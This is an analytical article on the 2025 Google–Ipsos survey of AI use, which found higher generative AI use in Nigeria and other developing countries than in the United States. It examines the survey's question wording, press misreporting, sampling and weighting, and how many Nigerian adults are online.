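# The Google–Ipsos survey that found higher AI use in developing countries than in the United States

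## What did the Google–Ipsos survey ask, and what did it find about AI use?

*Our Life with AI* is an annual international survey of what people know about artificial intelligence (AI), whether they use it and what they expect of it. Google commissions the survey, and the polling company Ipsos carries it out. For the third edition, Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, roughly 1,000 in each, between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The two companies published results on 15 January 2026. In Nigeria, 84% of respondents had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 40% in the United States.

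Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, video or audio on request. Ipsos gave respondents OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples. The survey counts anyone who used generative AI at least once in twelve months as a user, whether that is a Nigerian student who consults a chatbot every day or an American who tried one once.

Google has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells one of the three products that Ipsos named to respondents. But readers can check Google's account of the results against the topline, the document in which Ipsos published each question with the answers by country. The questions are numbered up to 35 and cover jobs, schools, trust and government as well as AI use. Questions 3 to 6 cover respondents' own use of AI. Ipsos conducted all the interviews online. It drew Americans from a panel that it recruits by random sampling,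 and respondents elsewhere from online panels and people browsing the web.

### Two questions about use

Ipsos asked about use in two ways. Question 3 was broad: "In the last twelve months, have you used an AI tool or application?" The question came with no definition of an AI tool, so a respondent could reasonably have counted a voice assistant or a translation app. On average across the 21 countries, 66% of respondents answered yes, 24% no, and 9% were not sure. In the United States, 54% answered yes, compared with 88% in Nigeria.

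In question 4, Ipsos asked more narrowly about "generative AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude", or the use of AI to make images, video or audio. An average of 62% answered yes, with 40% in the United States and 84% in Nigeria, so the headline comparison comes from this question. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026), the article announcing the results, also gives the 40% figure for the United States, in a chart of "AI chatbot use". The chart's title is slightly narrower than the question, since someone who had only made pictures with AI could also answer yes. Ipsos (2026) led its press release with the 66% from question 3.

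The size of the gap between Nigeria and the United States, and which country comes last, both depend on the question used. The gap is 34 percentage points on question 3, the broad question, and 44 on question 4, the narrow one, because the American figure falls by 14 points between the two while Nigeria's falls by 4. The American drop is the largest of any country, followed by Germany's at 9 points. Many Americans seem to have used something they regarded as AI but not a chatbot or an image generator. Japan comes last on question 3, at 46%, just below the United States, but the United States comes last on question 4, just below Japan.

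Question 4 is probably the better measure. Anyone who has used a generative AI tool has used an AI tool, so question 3, the broader question, should yield the higher figure everywhere. But it yielded the lower figure in three countries, Poland (58%, against 62% for question 4), Brazil (71% against 74%) and the United Arab Emirates (84% against 85%). The difference in the Emirates is small enough to ignore. Poland's is more informative, because 19% of Polish respondents were unsure how to answer question 3 and only 9% were unsure about question 4. Some of them presumably did not know whether they had used "an AI tool" until Ipsos named ChatGPT.

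Uncertain respondents cannot explain the low American figure, though. On question 4, only 7% of Americans were not sure, and 53% said no. Even if everyone who was unsure had used generative AI, the American share would rise to 47%, level with Germany and still far below Nigeria.

### The results by country

The table gives the answers to both questions for all 21 countries, sorted by the answers to question 4. The second column shows each country's World Bank income class at the time of the survey.

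| Country | Income class | Used generative AI (question 4) | Used any AI tool (question 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | 85% | 84% |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 84% | 88% |
| India | Lower-middle | 83% | 86% |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 74% | 71% |
| Singapore | High | 71% | 72% |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | 70% | 72% |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | 66% | 67% |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | 65% | 66% |
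| South Korea | High | 64% | 72% |
| Spain | High | 64% | 65% |
| Ireland | High | 62% | 66% |
| Poland | High | 62% | 58% |
| Italy | High | 59% | 63% |
| Australia | High | 56% | 63% |
| Belgium | High | 56% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | High | 56% | 62% |
| Canada | High | 52% | 60% |
| France | High | 51% | 58% |
| Germany | High | 47% | 56% |
| Japan | High | 42% | 46% |
| United States | High | 40% | 54% |
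| Average of the 21 countries | | 62% | 66% |

Ipsos puts the uncertainty at about 3 points either way for the United States and, after adjusting for weighting (counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population), at about 5 points for each of the other countries. The differences among the top three countries, and between Japan and the United States at the bottom, are therefore too small to rank them reliably. A gap of 44 points is too large to come from chance in selecting 1,000 people, although it might come from differences in the kind of people Ipsos reached in each country.

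The 62% in the last row is the simple average of the 21 country figures. It gives India and Ireland equal weight, so it does not estimate the share of adults who use generative AI, either worldwide or across these countries combined.

### Which of these countries are developing countries?

Google uses the term "emerging markets" rather than "developing countries", and reports 74% AI use in that group, compared with 63% in Asia-Pacific, 57% in Europe and 40% in the United States. The article does not list the countries in each group, but readers can infer them from the averages. The eight European countries in the table average 57%. Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea average 63%, but only 58% without India, so India must be in Google's Asia-Pacific group. That leaves Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina as the emerging markets, and their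 average is exactly 74%.

The match could be a coincidence, because the average would also round to 74% with India in place of the United Arab Emirates. A figure from another question shows that the group included the United Arab Emirates rather than India. Gomes (2026), in *Learners and educators are AI's new “super users”*, a Google blog post by the company's chief technologist for learning, reported that 63% of people in emerging markets think AI is more likely to improve students' results than to worsen them. In the topline, the six countries average 63% on that question with the United Arab Emirates included and 64% with India in its place.

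The grouping also fits Google's earlier practice. In *From innovation to application* (2025), Google and Ipsos' report on the previous edition of the survey, the emerging group consisted of Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and India was in Asia-Pacific. Ipsos replaced Chile with Argentina for the 2025 survey. The only inconsistency is that Google names India and Mexico as examples of emerging markets in the text of its 2026 article but leaves India out of that group in the chart.

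The 74% includes one of the richer countries in the survey, which has the highest use of all 21, and excludes the largest poor one, so it is not a figure for developing countries. The World Bank provides a firmer definition. Every July, it sorts economies by gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents divided by their number. For July 2025 to June 2026, the period that covers the survey, it classed economies as low income up to $1,135 per person, lower-middle income up to $4,495, upper-middle income up to $13,935, and high income above that. According to the World Bank's *Understanding country income*, a country's class reflects its level of development, so a developing country can be defined as one with low or middle income.

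Six countries in the survey meet this definition. India and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, and Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are upper-middle-income. The other fifteen, including Poland and the United Arab Emirates, are high-income. The surveyed countries have stayed in the same groups since. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that the July 2026 update moved six countries to a higher group (Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Togo and Viet Nam), but Ipsos had surveyed none of them. The income thresholds rose slightly with inflation, and the one between middle and high income rose to $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

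Regrouped in this way, the survey still supports the general claim. Use of generative AI averages about 74% in the six developing countries and about 58% in the fifteen high-income ones. Excluding the United Arab Emirates as a special case lowers the high-income average to 56%. Use is also higher in the two lower-middle-income countries, at 83% and 84%, than in the four upper-middle-income ones, which average 69%. On the broader question 3, developing countries are still ahead of high-income ones, but by a smaller margin, 75% to 63%.

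The average for developing countries is 16 points higher than the average for rich ones, a much smaller gap than the headline difference of 44 points between Nigeria and the United States. Nigeria has the second-highest figure in the survey, and the United States has the lowest. Nigeria is 10 points above the average for developing countries, and the United States is 18 points below the average for rich ones, so well over half of the 44-point gap comes from the two countries being unusual within their own groups. Other pairs of developing and rich countries barely differ, such as Mexico and Spain (66% and 64%) or Argentina and South Korea (65% and 64%). Singapore's figure is higher than those of three developing countries. Income class predicts AI use only loosely in this survey, and the spread among rich countries, from 40% to 85%, is wider than the spread among developing ones.

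The survey also covered none of the 25 economies that the World Bank classed as low-income that year, such as Uganda, Mozambique and Afghanistan. It covered only six of the 104 middle-income economies, and left out China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are all very populous. "Developing countries" in the headline finding therefore means six middle-income countries, four of them in the upper half of that range.

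Better-off respondents used AI somewhat more than average, even though better-off countries used it less. Google and Ipsos' *From experimental to essential* (2026), the full report on the survey, puts chatbot use at 68% among respondents with higher household incomes, compared with 62% overall. Use was 75% among the more highly educated and 79% among people under 35, while 58% of baby boomers had never used a chatbot. The country table therefore doesn't show that poverty itself goes with AI use, since the people who use it in Nigeria may well be the richer and younger Nigerians. Because young and educated people use AI more, a sample with too many of them would overstate use in any country.

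### What people use AI for

In question 5, Ipsos asked about fourteen purposes for using AI, from entertainment to mental health support. Nigeria's percentages were very high, including 93% for learning something new or understanding a complex topic (61% in the United States) and 91% for help with work (58% in the United States).

Google describes these figures as shares "of users", and they cannot be shares of all respondents. Only 54% of Americans had used any AI tool, so 61% cannot have used AI to learn something. Nigeria's 93% likewise exceeds the 88% there who had used any AI tool. In the report on the previous edition, Google and Ipsos also gave the base of the equivalent question as people who had used AI in the last twelve months. The topline could suggest otherwise, because according to a note at its head, results refer to all respondents unless labeled differently, and question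 5 has no such label.

It is therefore unclear whether "users" means those who said yes to question 3 or to question 4. If Ipsos pooled the users from all the countries, countries with more users count for more in the overall percentages for question 5, so we can test which group reproduces the published figures. Weighting countries by their users from question 3 gives the published figure for thirteen of the fourteen purposes, compared with seven when using question 4. The base is very probably everyone who had used any AI tool, so multiplying each share by the percentage of people in that country who said yes to question 3 gives a rough estimate for the whole sample.

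| Purpose, past twelve months | Nigeria, share of AI users | US, share of AI users | Nigeria, estimated share of all respondents | US, estimated share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning something new or understanding a complex topic | 93% | 61% | 82% | 33% |
| Help with work | 91% | 58% | 80% | 31% |
| Help with learning or schoolwork | 86% | 41% | 76% | 22% |
| Exploring a new business, more income or a career change | 80% | 17% | 70% | 9% |
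| Advice on a personal or professional problem | 80% | 27% | 70% | 15% |
| Entertainment or exploration | 73% | 54% | 64% | 29% |
| Companionship or support | 55% | 12% | 48% | 6% |

The estimates for work deserve the most caution because work is the only purpose for which the calculated total differed from the published one, by one point. Ipsos may have asked only a smaller group, such as people with jobs, about using AI for work.

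The gap between the two countries is wider among all respondents than among users alone, because a larger share of Nigerians used AI. Nigerian users were about one and a half times as likely as American users to have learned something with AI, and the ratio rises to about two and a half when all respondents are counted. For exploring a business or a new career, it rises from nearly five to between seven and eight.

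Rich and developing countries also differ most on that last purpose. On average, nearly 60% of users in the six developing countries had used AI for it, against just over 30% in the high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for entertainment, with averages of 71% and 62%, and the highest figure in any country is Poland's 83%. The business question is broad, however, because it combines starting a business, "making more money" and changing careers. Someone who once asked a chatbot for ideas about a second income would answer yes, as would someone who used it to draft a business plan.

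Another reason to compare the countries cautiously is that at least 55% of Nigerian users said yes to each of the fourteen purposes, while only two purposes passed 55% among American users. The answers to question 5 don't show whether Nigerians who use AI use it for nearly everything or are more inclined than Americans to say yes to a list of this kind. The order of purposes within each country is more reliable than the differences between countries. In both countries, learning something new ranks first and work second.

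### Who uses AI a lot?

Questions 3 and 4 don't measure how often people use AI, because using it once in a year is enough to count. Question 6 comes closest to measuring frequency. Respondents chose among three statements: they were already using AI a lot in their work or life, they were open to doing more with it but wanted to be more confident about how, or they were not open to using it more even if they became more confident.

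The first statement was chosen by 39% of Nigerians and 9% of Americans. Similar shares, 55% and 57%, chose the middle one. The remaining 6% of Nigerians and 33% of Americans were not open to using AI more. Combined with the answers to question 4, these results suggest that a little under half of generative AI users in Nigeria, and between a fifth and a quarter of those in the United States, consider themselves heavy users.

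Question 6 measures AI use only roughly. "A lot" has no fixed meaning, so a person who opens a chatbot twice a week might choose that answer if few of their friends use one, but not if their colleagues have one open all day. The statements also mix behaviour with attitude, so none fits someone who uses AI now and then, feels confident about it and is content with that level of use.

The share of people who use AI a lot varies widely among the six developing countries. It averages 28% there and 18% in the high-income countries, and most of that difference comes from India (44%) and Nigeria (39%). South Africa (27%) and Brazil (23%) are close to South Korea (25%) and Singapore (21%), and Mexico and Australia are both at 19%. Argentina (16%) is below Germany (20%), even though 65% of Argentines had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 47% of Germans.

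## How did Google and the press report the results, and where do the figures conflict?

Google reported that average AI use across the surveyed countries rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, and that use in the United States rose from 20% to 29% to 40% over the same years. But Ipsos gave the 2025 average as 66%, "up 18% from 2024 and 28% from 2023".

Ipsos and Google used the same figures for 2023 and 2024, but for 2025 Ipsos used the broad question 3 and Google used the narrower question 4. Ipsos gives increases in percentage points, so a rise from 48% to 66% is 18 points, or 38% in relative terms. The companies' statements about majorities also differ because they used different questions. Ipsos reported that over half of respondents had used AI in 20 of the 21 countries, which is true of question 3, where Japan is the only exception. Google wrote of majorities in "all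 but a few countries", and on question 4 the exceptions are Germany, Japan and the United States.

### How the question changed

For the first survey, Ipsos (2024) interviewed about 17,000 adults in 17 countries in October and November 2023. It asked whether they had used an AI application, a customer service chat program or an internet search program in the last twelve months. A year later, Ipsos asked only about an AI application, and in 2025 it split the subject into two questions. The examples in the questions also changed. The 2023 wording included Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini.

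| Survey | What Ipsos asked about | Average | Average of the 15 countries in all three surveys | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "An AI application such as ChatGPT or Bard" | 38% | 38% | 20% | Not surveyed |
| 2024 | "an AI application (such as ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude)" | 48% | 47% | 29% | 70% |
| 2025, question 3 | "an AI tool or application" | 66% | 65% | 54% | 88% |
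| 2025, question 4 | Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or AI used to make images, video or audio | 62% | 62% | 40% | 84% |

The 2024 question shares the broad term "AI application" with question 3 of the 2025 survey and the three named chatbots with question 4, so neither 2025 question continues the series exactly. The choice between them makes little difference to the rise in average use (14 or 18 points) but a large difference to the rise in the United States (11 or 25 points). It also determines whether Nigeria's lead over the United States grew. From 41 points in 2024, the lead rose to 44 on question 4 but fell to 34 on question 3.

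Google's choice of question 4 seems better, since people answering it had the same three products in mind as in 2024. But question 4 also counts people who had only made pictures or audio with AI, some of whom might have answered no in 2024. The 2023 wording may have lowered that year's figure, because respondents could report a company's help bot separately and had less reason to count it as an AI application. These changes would tend to make growth look faster, though the published results don't show by how much.

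Growth in a single country can vary widely from year to year, so one year's change is weak evidence of a trend. In Poland, use rose by 2 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and then by 21. In Germany, it rose by 11 points and then by 2. The clearer wording may explain part of Poland's jump, since the share of Poles who were not sure fell from 14% to 9%.

Changes in the list of countries had much less effect. Ipsos dropped Sweden after 2023 and added Canada, Chile, Italy, Nigeria and South Korea. In 2025, Ireland and Argentina replaced the Netherlands and Chile. The 15 countries surveyed every time have almost the same averages as the full lists. Their average rose 23 points in two years, which is probably too much for wording alone to explain.

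Among the same 15 countries, average AI use was higher in the developing countries than in the high-income ones in all three surveys. The four developing countries, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa, averaged 47%, 55% and 73%, and the eleven high-income countries averaged 35%, 44% and 57%. The 2025 figures use question 4. Before rounding, the gap was about 11 points in the first two surveys and 16 in the third. Japan and the United States had the two lowest figures each time.

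### Has learning overtaken entertainment?

Google also reported that the leading use of AI had shifted from casual experimentation in 2024 to learning by 2025. Gomes called learning the top motivation "for the first time", and the news site Axios repeated the point.

This comparison uses two different lists of purposes. In 2024, Ipsos asked users about four purposes, and the most common was entertainment or exploration, at 76%. In 2025 it asked about fourteen, and the most common, learning something new or understanding a complex topic (74%), had not been on the 2024 list. The most similar purpose on both lists, help with learning or schoolwork, fell from 61% of users to 55%. That fall may not be real either, because the 2025 percentages very probably cover everyone who had used any AI tool, a broader group than the 2024 users.

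The ranking of the purposes that Ipsos listed in both years gives some support to Google's account. Help with work, at 74%, was just behind entertainment in 2024, but just ahead of it in 2025, at 70% to 66%. A shift from entertainment towards practical use is therefore plausible, but the claim about learning depends on an option that Ipsos first offered in 2025.

### The announcement in Nigeria

Google's regional offices issued their own announcements, and the Nigerian one mixed the two questions. Taiwo Kola-Ogunlade, Google's communications manager for West Africa, said on 20 January 2026 that 88% of Nigerian adults had used an AI chatbot, up 18 points from 2024, compared with a global average of 62%. Peoples Gazette's *Nigeria leading in global AI adoption for learning, entrepreneurship* (2026) carried the statement, and other Nigerian outlets repeated the figures.

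Nigeria's 88%, up 18 points from 70% in the 2024 survey, comes from question 3, which didn't mention chatbots. The global average of 62% comes from question 4. Nigeria leads the average by 22 points on both questions, with 88% against 66% on question 3 and 84% against 62% on question 4. ITPulse's *AI usage places Nigerians 88% ahead of global average of 62%* (2026) gives a lead of 26 points because it compares Nigeria's figure from question 3 with the average from question 4.

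The mistake also makes Nigeria's growth look exceptional. On question 4, use in Nigeria rose by 14 points in a year, and so did the average. On question 3, both rose by 18 points. Nigeria was already 22 points above the average in 2024, and its lead did not grow.

The mixing looks like a mistake, since Google's South African office used question 4 under the same "AI chatbot" label. According to IT-Online, the office announced that 70% of South African adults had used a chatbot, up 25 points from 2023. The figure for question 3 was 72%. Malinga (2026), in *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions*, described the 25-point rise as "a 25% increase", but a rise from 45% to 70% is an increase of more than 50%.

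Umeh (2026), in *93% of Nigerians use AI to master complex topics*, applied a percentage of AI users to the whole country. The headline cannot be right, because the same article reports that only 88% of adults had used a chatbot. The share of all Nigerian respondents who had used AI for this purpose is nearer 82%. The statement that Peoples Gazette carried correctly applies the 93% to users, but it applies the figures for work (91%) and for new businesses or careers (80%) to "Nigerians". The work figure may cover only users with jobs, as it did in 2024.

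Condia's *Nigeria tops global AI adoption charts as usage jumps 18 points* reported that the 93% was up from 81% a year earlier. In the 2024 topline, however, Nigeria's figure for the closest purpose, help with learning or schoolwork, is 92%, and the 81% in that row is India's.

### What people used the results to argue

Google drew two arguments from the survey. The first is that using AI makes people more optimistic about it. In 2025, 86% of people who used AI a lot were more excited about its possibilities than concerned about its risks, compared with 69% of all users and 29% of non-users. Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* (2024) had made the same argument from the first survey, under the heading "Experiencing is believing". The comparison doesn't show whether use causes optimism, since people who already like the idea of AI may be more willing to try it.

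Google did not mention a fall in excitement that fits this argument poorly. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025), written by Google's president of global affairs, highlighted a rise in excitement from 50% to 57% in the second survey. In 2025 the figure fell to 53%, even though use rose by 14 points. Google's article on the 2025 results gives the 53% without the earlier 57%, although it compares other answers with those of previous years.

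The second argument is about regulation. Google reported that 58% of people consider AI innovation more important than protecting industries through regulation, while 41% consider protection more important. The year before, Walker had described a nearly identical result as a preference for supporting AI advances over "restrictive regulations". The question doesn't support so broad a reading, because respondents had to choose between fostering advances "in science, medicine, and other fields" and protecting industries that AI might affect. They had no option to support safety tests for AI or rules on personal data.

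Developing countries were also split. In Nigeria, 71% chose innovation, the highest share in the survey, but majorities chose regulation in India (54%) and South Africa (53%), as well as in Ireland (52%). India has one of the highest rates of AI use in the survey, so widespread use does not always come with a preference for innovation.

In the United States, Axios' *AI+* (2026) argued, without explaining how, that Americans' lower use, excitement and confidence "could shape who sets the rules and norms" for AI. Widespread use could give a government more reason to regulate AI, but it gives that government no control over companies based abroad, and American companies make all three of the products that Ipsos named. Axios also did not expect Americans' hesitation to slow the technology companies much.

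Nigerian coverage treated the result as a national achievement. Pulse Nigeria's *Google Report Shows Nigerians Use AI For Learning And Business* (2026) said that Nigeria "now leads the world in everyday AI use". Nigeria comes first on question 3 but not on question 4, and more Indians than Nigerians said they were using AI a lot.

Condia's coverage was more doubtful, warning that dependence on foreign-built tools could limit how much of the economic value stays in Nigeria. But it cited mobile money as a hopeful precedent, because early adoption eventually led to a strong local industry. The survey can't show whether AI will follow the same course, because Ipsos asked people what they use AI for, not who earns money from it.

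WeeTracker's *AI Is Eating Nigeria Faster Than Expected Amid Comforts And Concerns* (2026) raised the concern that Nigerians trust AI without understanding it, because only 27% claimed to know a lot about it. The concern may be justified, but this figure is weak evidence for it. By their own account, Nigerians are among the better-informed respondents, since the survey average was 14% and only 8% of Americans claimed to know a lot.

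### Google's interest in the results

Google has a commercial interest in AI as the seller of Gemini, and it also has an interest in policy. It published the results on its public policy website, and its *Our views on AI Policy* sets out its priorities for governments. Oluka's (2025) *AI Adoption*, which reported the second survey to Nigerian readers, ended with Google's recommendations to governments. A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing the questions as well as by presenting the answers, and Google could use the answer to the question on regulation.

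Ipsos published toplines for all three surveys. *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2025* (Azevedo Lohr, 2025) also provides the data tables and full methodology of the second survey for download. Readers can find the error in the Nigerian announcement by checking it against the 2025 topline. The topline also includes results that are awkward for Google, such as the finding that 58% of Americans think technology companies are introducing AI irresponsibly.

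Google has also published research that points to much lower AI use in India. India Business and Trade's *AI interest soars in India, yet only 31% adoption* reported on a study by Google and the market research company Kantar, in which 31% of respondents had used a generative AI tool. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, the figure for India was 69%. Much of the 38-point gap is probably due to sampling, because Kantar interviewed people face to face in a random household survey, whereas Ipsos interviewed people who were already online. The surveys took place only weeks apart, and Kantar's respondents should, if anything, have been the heavier users. According to the method note in Google's *75% of Indians desire a daily growth collaborator*, they were aged 18 to 44, lived in 18 cities and came from better-off households.

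## Whom do the percentages for Nigeria and the United States describe?

The headline figure for the United States, 40%, describes nearly all adults in the country, including people who had no internet access until Ipsos provided it. The Nigerian figure, 84%, describes people who were already online and willing to take surveys. Only about half of Nigerian adults are online. If almost none of the others use generative AI, the share of all Nigerian adults who use it is probably much closer to 40% than to 84%.

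### How Ipsos recruited Americans

Ipsos interviewed Americans through KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer its surveys online. To recruit them, Ipsos selects addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list, which covers practically every home in the country. According to *KnowledgePanel*, Ipsos' guide to the method, each selected household receives an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and another letter. After about five weeks, Ipsos telephones households that have not replied, if it can match the address to a number. People can join by posting back a paper form, calling a free number or filling in a form online.

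Households without internet access can join too, because the invitation comes by post and the form can be on paper. Ipsos then gives these households a tablet and pays for mobile data, according to *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics*, an Ipsos memo for researchers who use the panel. For each survey, Ipsos draws a random sample of the members. The result is a probability sample, one drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that each person's chance of selection is known. A pensioner who had never been online before joining could therefore be among the 53% of Americans who said they had not used generative AI.

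Few households accept the invitation, however. Ipsos (2021) reported that it selected 40,000 addresses in one round of recruitment in 2019 and gained 2,019 recruits, or 5%. Although Ipsos selects addresses at random, people who like new technology may be more likely to accept an invitation to an online panel. In its memo, Ipsos cites a study of drinking in which researchers telephoned more than 600 people who had refused to join. Their answers about risk factors for alcohol dependence did not differ significantly from those of members, but the study doesn't show whether members use AI as much as other Americans do.

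### How Ipsos found respondents elsewhere

In the other 20 countries, Ipsos used opt-in samples, for which nobody knows what chance any given person had of being selected. Some respondents had signed up for online panels run by Ipsos or its partners. Others came from "river" sampling, in which a link or advertisement on a website invites visitors to take a survey. People who spend more time online are more likely to see such a link, and people who are never online can't see it at all.

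Ipsos draws these samples from pools of volunteers, so they represent only those volunteers, even though Ipsos describes them as "randomly drawn" from its sources. It sets targets for the number of respondents in each demographic group to keep the samples from becoming too lopsided.

Language may narrow the Nigerian sample further. In the 2024 survey, Ipsos interviewed people in Nigeria, India and South Africa only in English, so a Nigerian who reads only Hausa could not take part. Americans could answer in English or Spanish.

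### What weighting can and cannot repair

Ipsos then weighted the answers to match each country's population. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 respondents have a higher education, and that 90% of those 80 use AI, compared with 60% of the other 20. The unweighted result is 84%. But if only 40% of the country's adults have a higher education, each educated respondent counts as half a person and each of the others as three, which gives a weighted result of 72%.

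Ipsos matches several traits at once through a procedure called raking, adjusting the weights for one trait after another and repeating the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. In the 20 opt-in countries, the traits were gender, age, region and, where figures were available, education. In the United States, Ipsos also weighted by household income, race and ethnicity, language, and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. A Nigerian sample with the right numbers of women, young people and graduates could still contain too many well-off city dwellers.

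Weighting works only if the respondents in each group resemble the people in that group who did not respond. In the invented example, the 20 less educated respondents are all online, since they took an online survey. Suppose half of the country's less educated adults are offline and never use AI. The true rate among the less educated is then 30% rather than 60%, and the true national rate is 54%. Weighting cannot correct the 72% because the sample contains no offline people to count more heavily.

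### What the 2024 counts show

Ipsos's second survey, from 2024, shows how much weighting changed the results. Ipsos asked some follow-up questions only of people who said they had used AI, and its topline gives the unweighted number of these people in each country. The table compares those counts with the published percentages for ten of the 21 countries.

| Country | Used AI, before weighting | Used AI, as published | Change in points |
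|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 85.3% (853 of 1,000) | 70% | −15 |
| India | 78.7% (787 of 1,000) | 69% | −10 |
| United Arab Emirates | 78.1% (781 of 1,000) | 71% | −7 |
| Mexico | 50.2% (502 of 1,000) | 43% | −7 |
| Poland | 47.1% (471 of 1,000) | 41% | −6 |
| South Africa | 56.5% (565 of 1,000) | 55% | −2 |
| Brazil | 55.0% (550 of 1,000) | 54% | −1 |
| Canada | 41.1% (411 of 1,000) | 41% | 0 |
| Japan | 28.3% (283 of 1,000) | 28% | 0 |
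| United States | 27.2% (282 of 1,036) | 29% | +2 |

After weighting, the 147 respondents in Nigeria who had not used AI, or were not sure, represented 30% of the population. On average, each of them counted as about two people and each AI user as about four-fifths of a person. Ipsos did not weight by AI use, so a shift this large means that the overrepresented groups were also the most likely to use AI. These were probably young and highly educated people.

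Weighting cut Nigeria's lead over the United States from 58 points to 41, so a good part of the raw difference came from the kind of Nigerians who took the survey. The remaining lead depends heavily on a small number of Nigerians from groups that Ipsos found hard to reach. If the less educated Nigerians who take online surveys are keener on technology than other less educated Nigerians, weighting gives their answers more influence.

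Canada's figure hardly changed, which shows either that the sample's mix of ages, regions and education levels was about right or that those traits made little difference to AI use. The sample could still be inaccurate if it had too many technology enthusiasts within every group. The small changes in South Africa and Brazil call for the same caution, especially since Ipsos lacked education figures for some countries and did not specify which ones.

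### How many Nigerian adults are online?

The most direct evidence comes from surveys that ask adults whether they use the internet. GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, runs one that interviews nationally representative samples face to face and included Nigeria in 2024, according to its report *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Jaiyeola's *Mobile internet boom bypasses six in 10 Nigerian women* reported that 35% of Nigerian women and 52% of men used mobile internet that year. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, that is about 44% of adults.

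The 2025 figures are higher. MEXC's *Despite improvement, only 49% of women still own a smartphone in Nigeria* (2026) gives GSMA's results as 42% of women and 56% of men, or about 49% of adults. The article also puts the gap between women and men at 28%, but 42% is only 25% lower than 56%. One of the three numbers is probably wrong, but changing the figure for either women or men to match the 28% gap leaves the average between 48% and 50%.

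The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a survey of people aged 15 and over, suggests that a slightly higher share of Nigerians use the internet. In 2024, 552 of its 1,000 respondents in Nigeria were internet users, and 373 of those went online daily. These counts are unweighted, and the World Bank warns against reading them as population estimates.

Statistics for people of all ages are harder to use because about half of Nigerians are children, many of them too young to go online, so the share of adults online should be higher than the share of the whole population. StatHub's *Nigeria Technology Statistics* puts the latter at 39% in 2023, and Intelpoint's *54.3% of Nigeria’s population, about 128.3 million people, are still unconnected* implies about 46%, or 108 million people, in January 2025. If a quarter of those 108 million were under 18, roughly 70% of adults would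 be online. That estimate is well above what adults tell GSMA and the World Bank, and it depends on a guess about how many users are children, so the surveys of adults deserve more weight.

The figures from Nigeria's telecoms regulator look higher still, but they count subscriptions, not people. MEA Tech Watch's *Nigeria’s Digital Surge* (2026) reported 151.6 million internet subscriptions in January 2026. DataReportal's *Digital 2024* (2024) puts Nigeria's 36.7 million social media users at 32.0% of the adult population, which implies only about 115 million adults in early 2024. Many Nigerians must therefore have more than one subscription. For the same reason, the regulator's "broadband penetration" of 53% does not mean that 53% of Nigerians use broadband.

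The best estimate for the time of the Google survey is thus about 49%, with a reasonable range of 44% to 55%. Few countries in international surveys have so many people offline. In surveys of 24 countries in early 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 9% of adults did not use the internet. The offline half of Nigeria's population also probably differs from the online half in ways that matter for AI use. Across low- and middle-income countries, rural adults were 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet in 2024, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *130m Nigerians lack mobile Internet access*.

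### How many of all Nigerian adults use AI?

The simplest assumption is that Ipsos's 84% is right for Nigerian adults who are online and that nobody offline uses generative AI. Since 49% of adults are online, the national rate would be 0.49 × 84%, or 41%, compared with the American figure of 40%.

On this assumption, Nigeria is ahead of the United States only if more than about 48% of its adults are online (40 divided by 84). Some estimates of internet access are above that threshold and others below, so we can't tell from them which country is ahead. On question 3, about any AI tool, the threshold is 61% (54 divided by 88), and neither GSMA nor the World Bank found that many Nigerians online. If the American figure is too low, as some other surveys suggest, both thresholds should be higher.

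The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Some adults who count as offline may have used AI, because the surveys cover different periods. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) explains that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counts people as internet users if they have been online in the last three months. The World Bank asked about the same period, but Ipsos asked about AI use over twelve months. A student who last went online eight months ago could therefore count as both offline and an AI user. If 10% of offline adults had used generative AI, the threshold on question 4 would fall from 48% to about 41%.

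The rate among online adults may also be lower than 84%, because people who volunteer for online surveys may use AI more than other people online. If the true rate is 70%, which is an arbitrary but not extreme assumption, the threshold rises to 57%.

On the other hand, the 84% could be too low for online adults. Ipsos weighted the Nigerian sample to match all adults rather than online adults, which gave less educated respondents more influence than they would have in a sample of internet users. Multiplying the 84% by the share of adults online may therefore correct twice for the survey's exclusion of offline adults. If the true rate among online adults is 90%, the threshold falls to 44%.

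The table shows how the estimated national rate varies with these assumptions. The last row gives the American figure for comparison.

| Share of Nigerian adults online | Question 4: 84% of online adults, nobody offline | Question 4: 70% of online adults, nobody offline | Question 4: 84% of online adults, 10% of offline adults | Question 3: 88% of online adults, nobody offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
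| 44% | 37% | 31% | 43% | 39% |
| 49% | 41% | 34% | 46% | 43% |
| 55% | 46% | 39% | 51% | 48% |
| 70% | 59% | 49% | 62% | 62% |
| United States | 40% | 40% | 40% | 54% |

None of the estimates comes close to 84%. For that figure to hold nationally, offline Nigerians would have to use generative AI as often as online ones. On question 4, Nigeria could be somewhat behind or well ahead of the United States, but the two countries are fairly close under the most likely estimates of how many adults are online. On question 3, Nigeria is behind unless far more of its adults are online than GSMA found.

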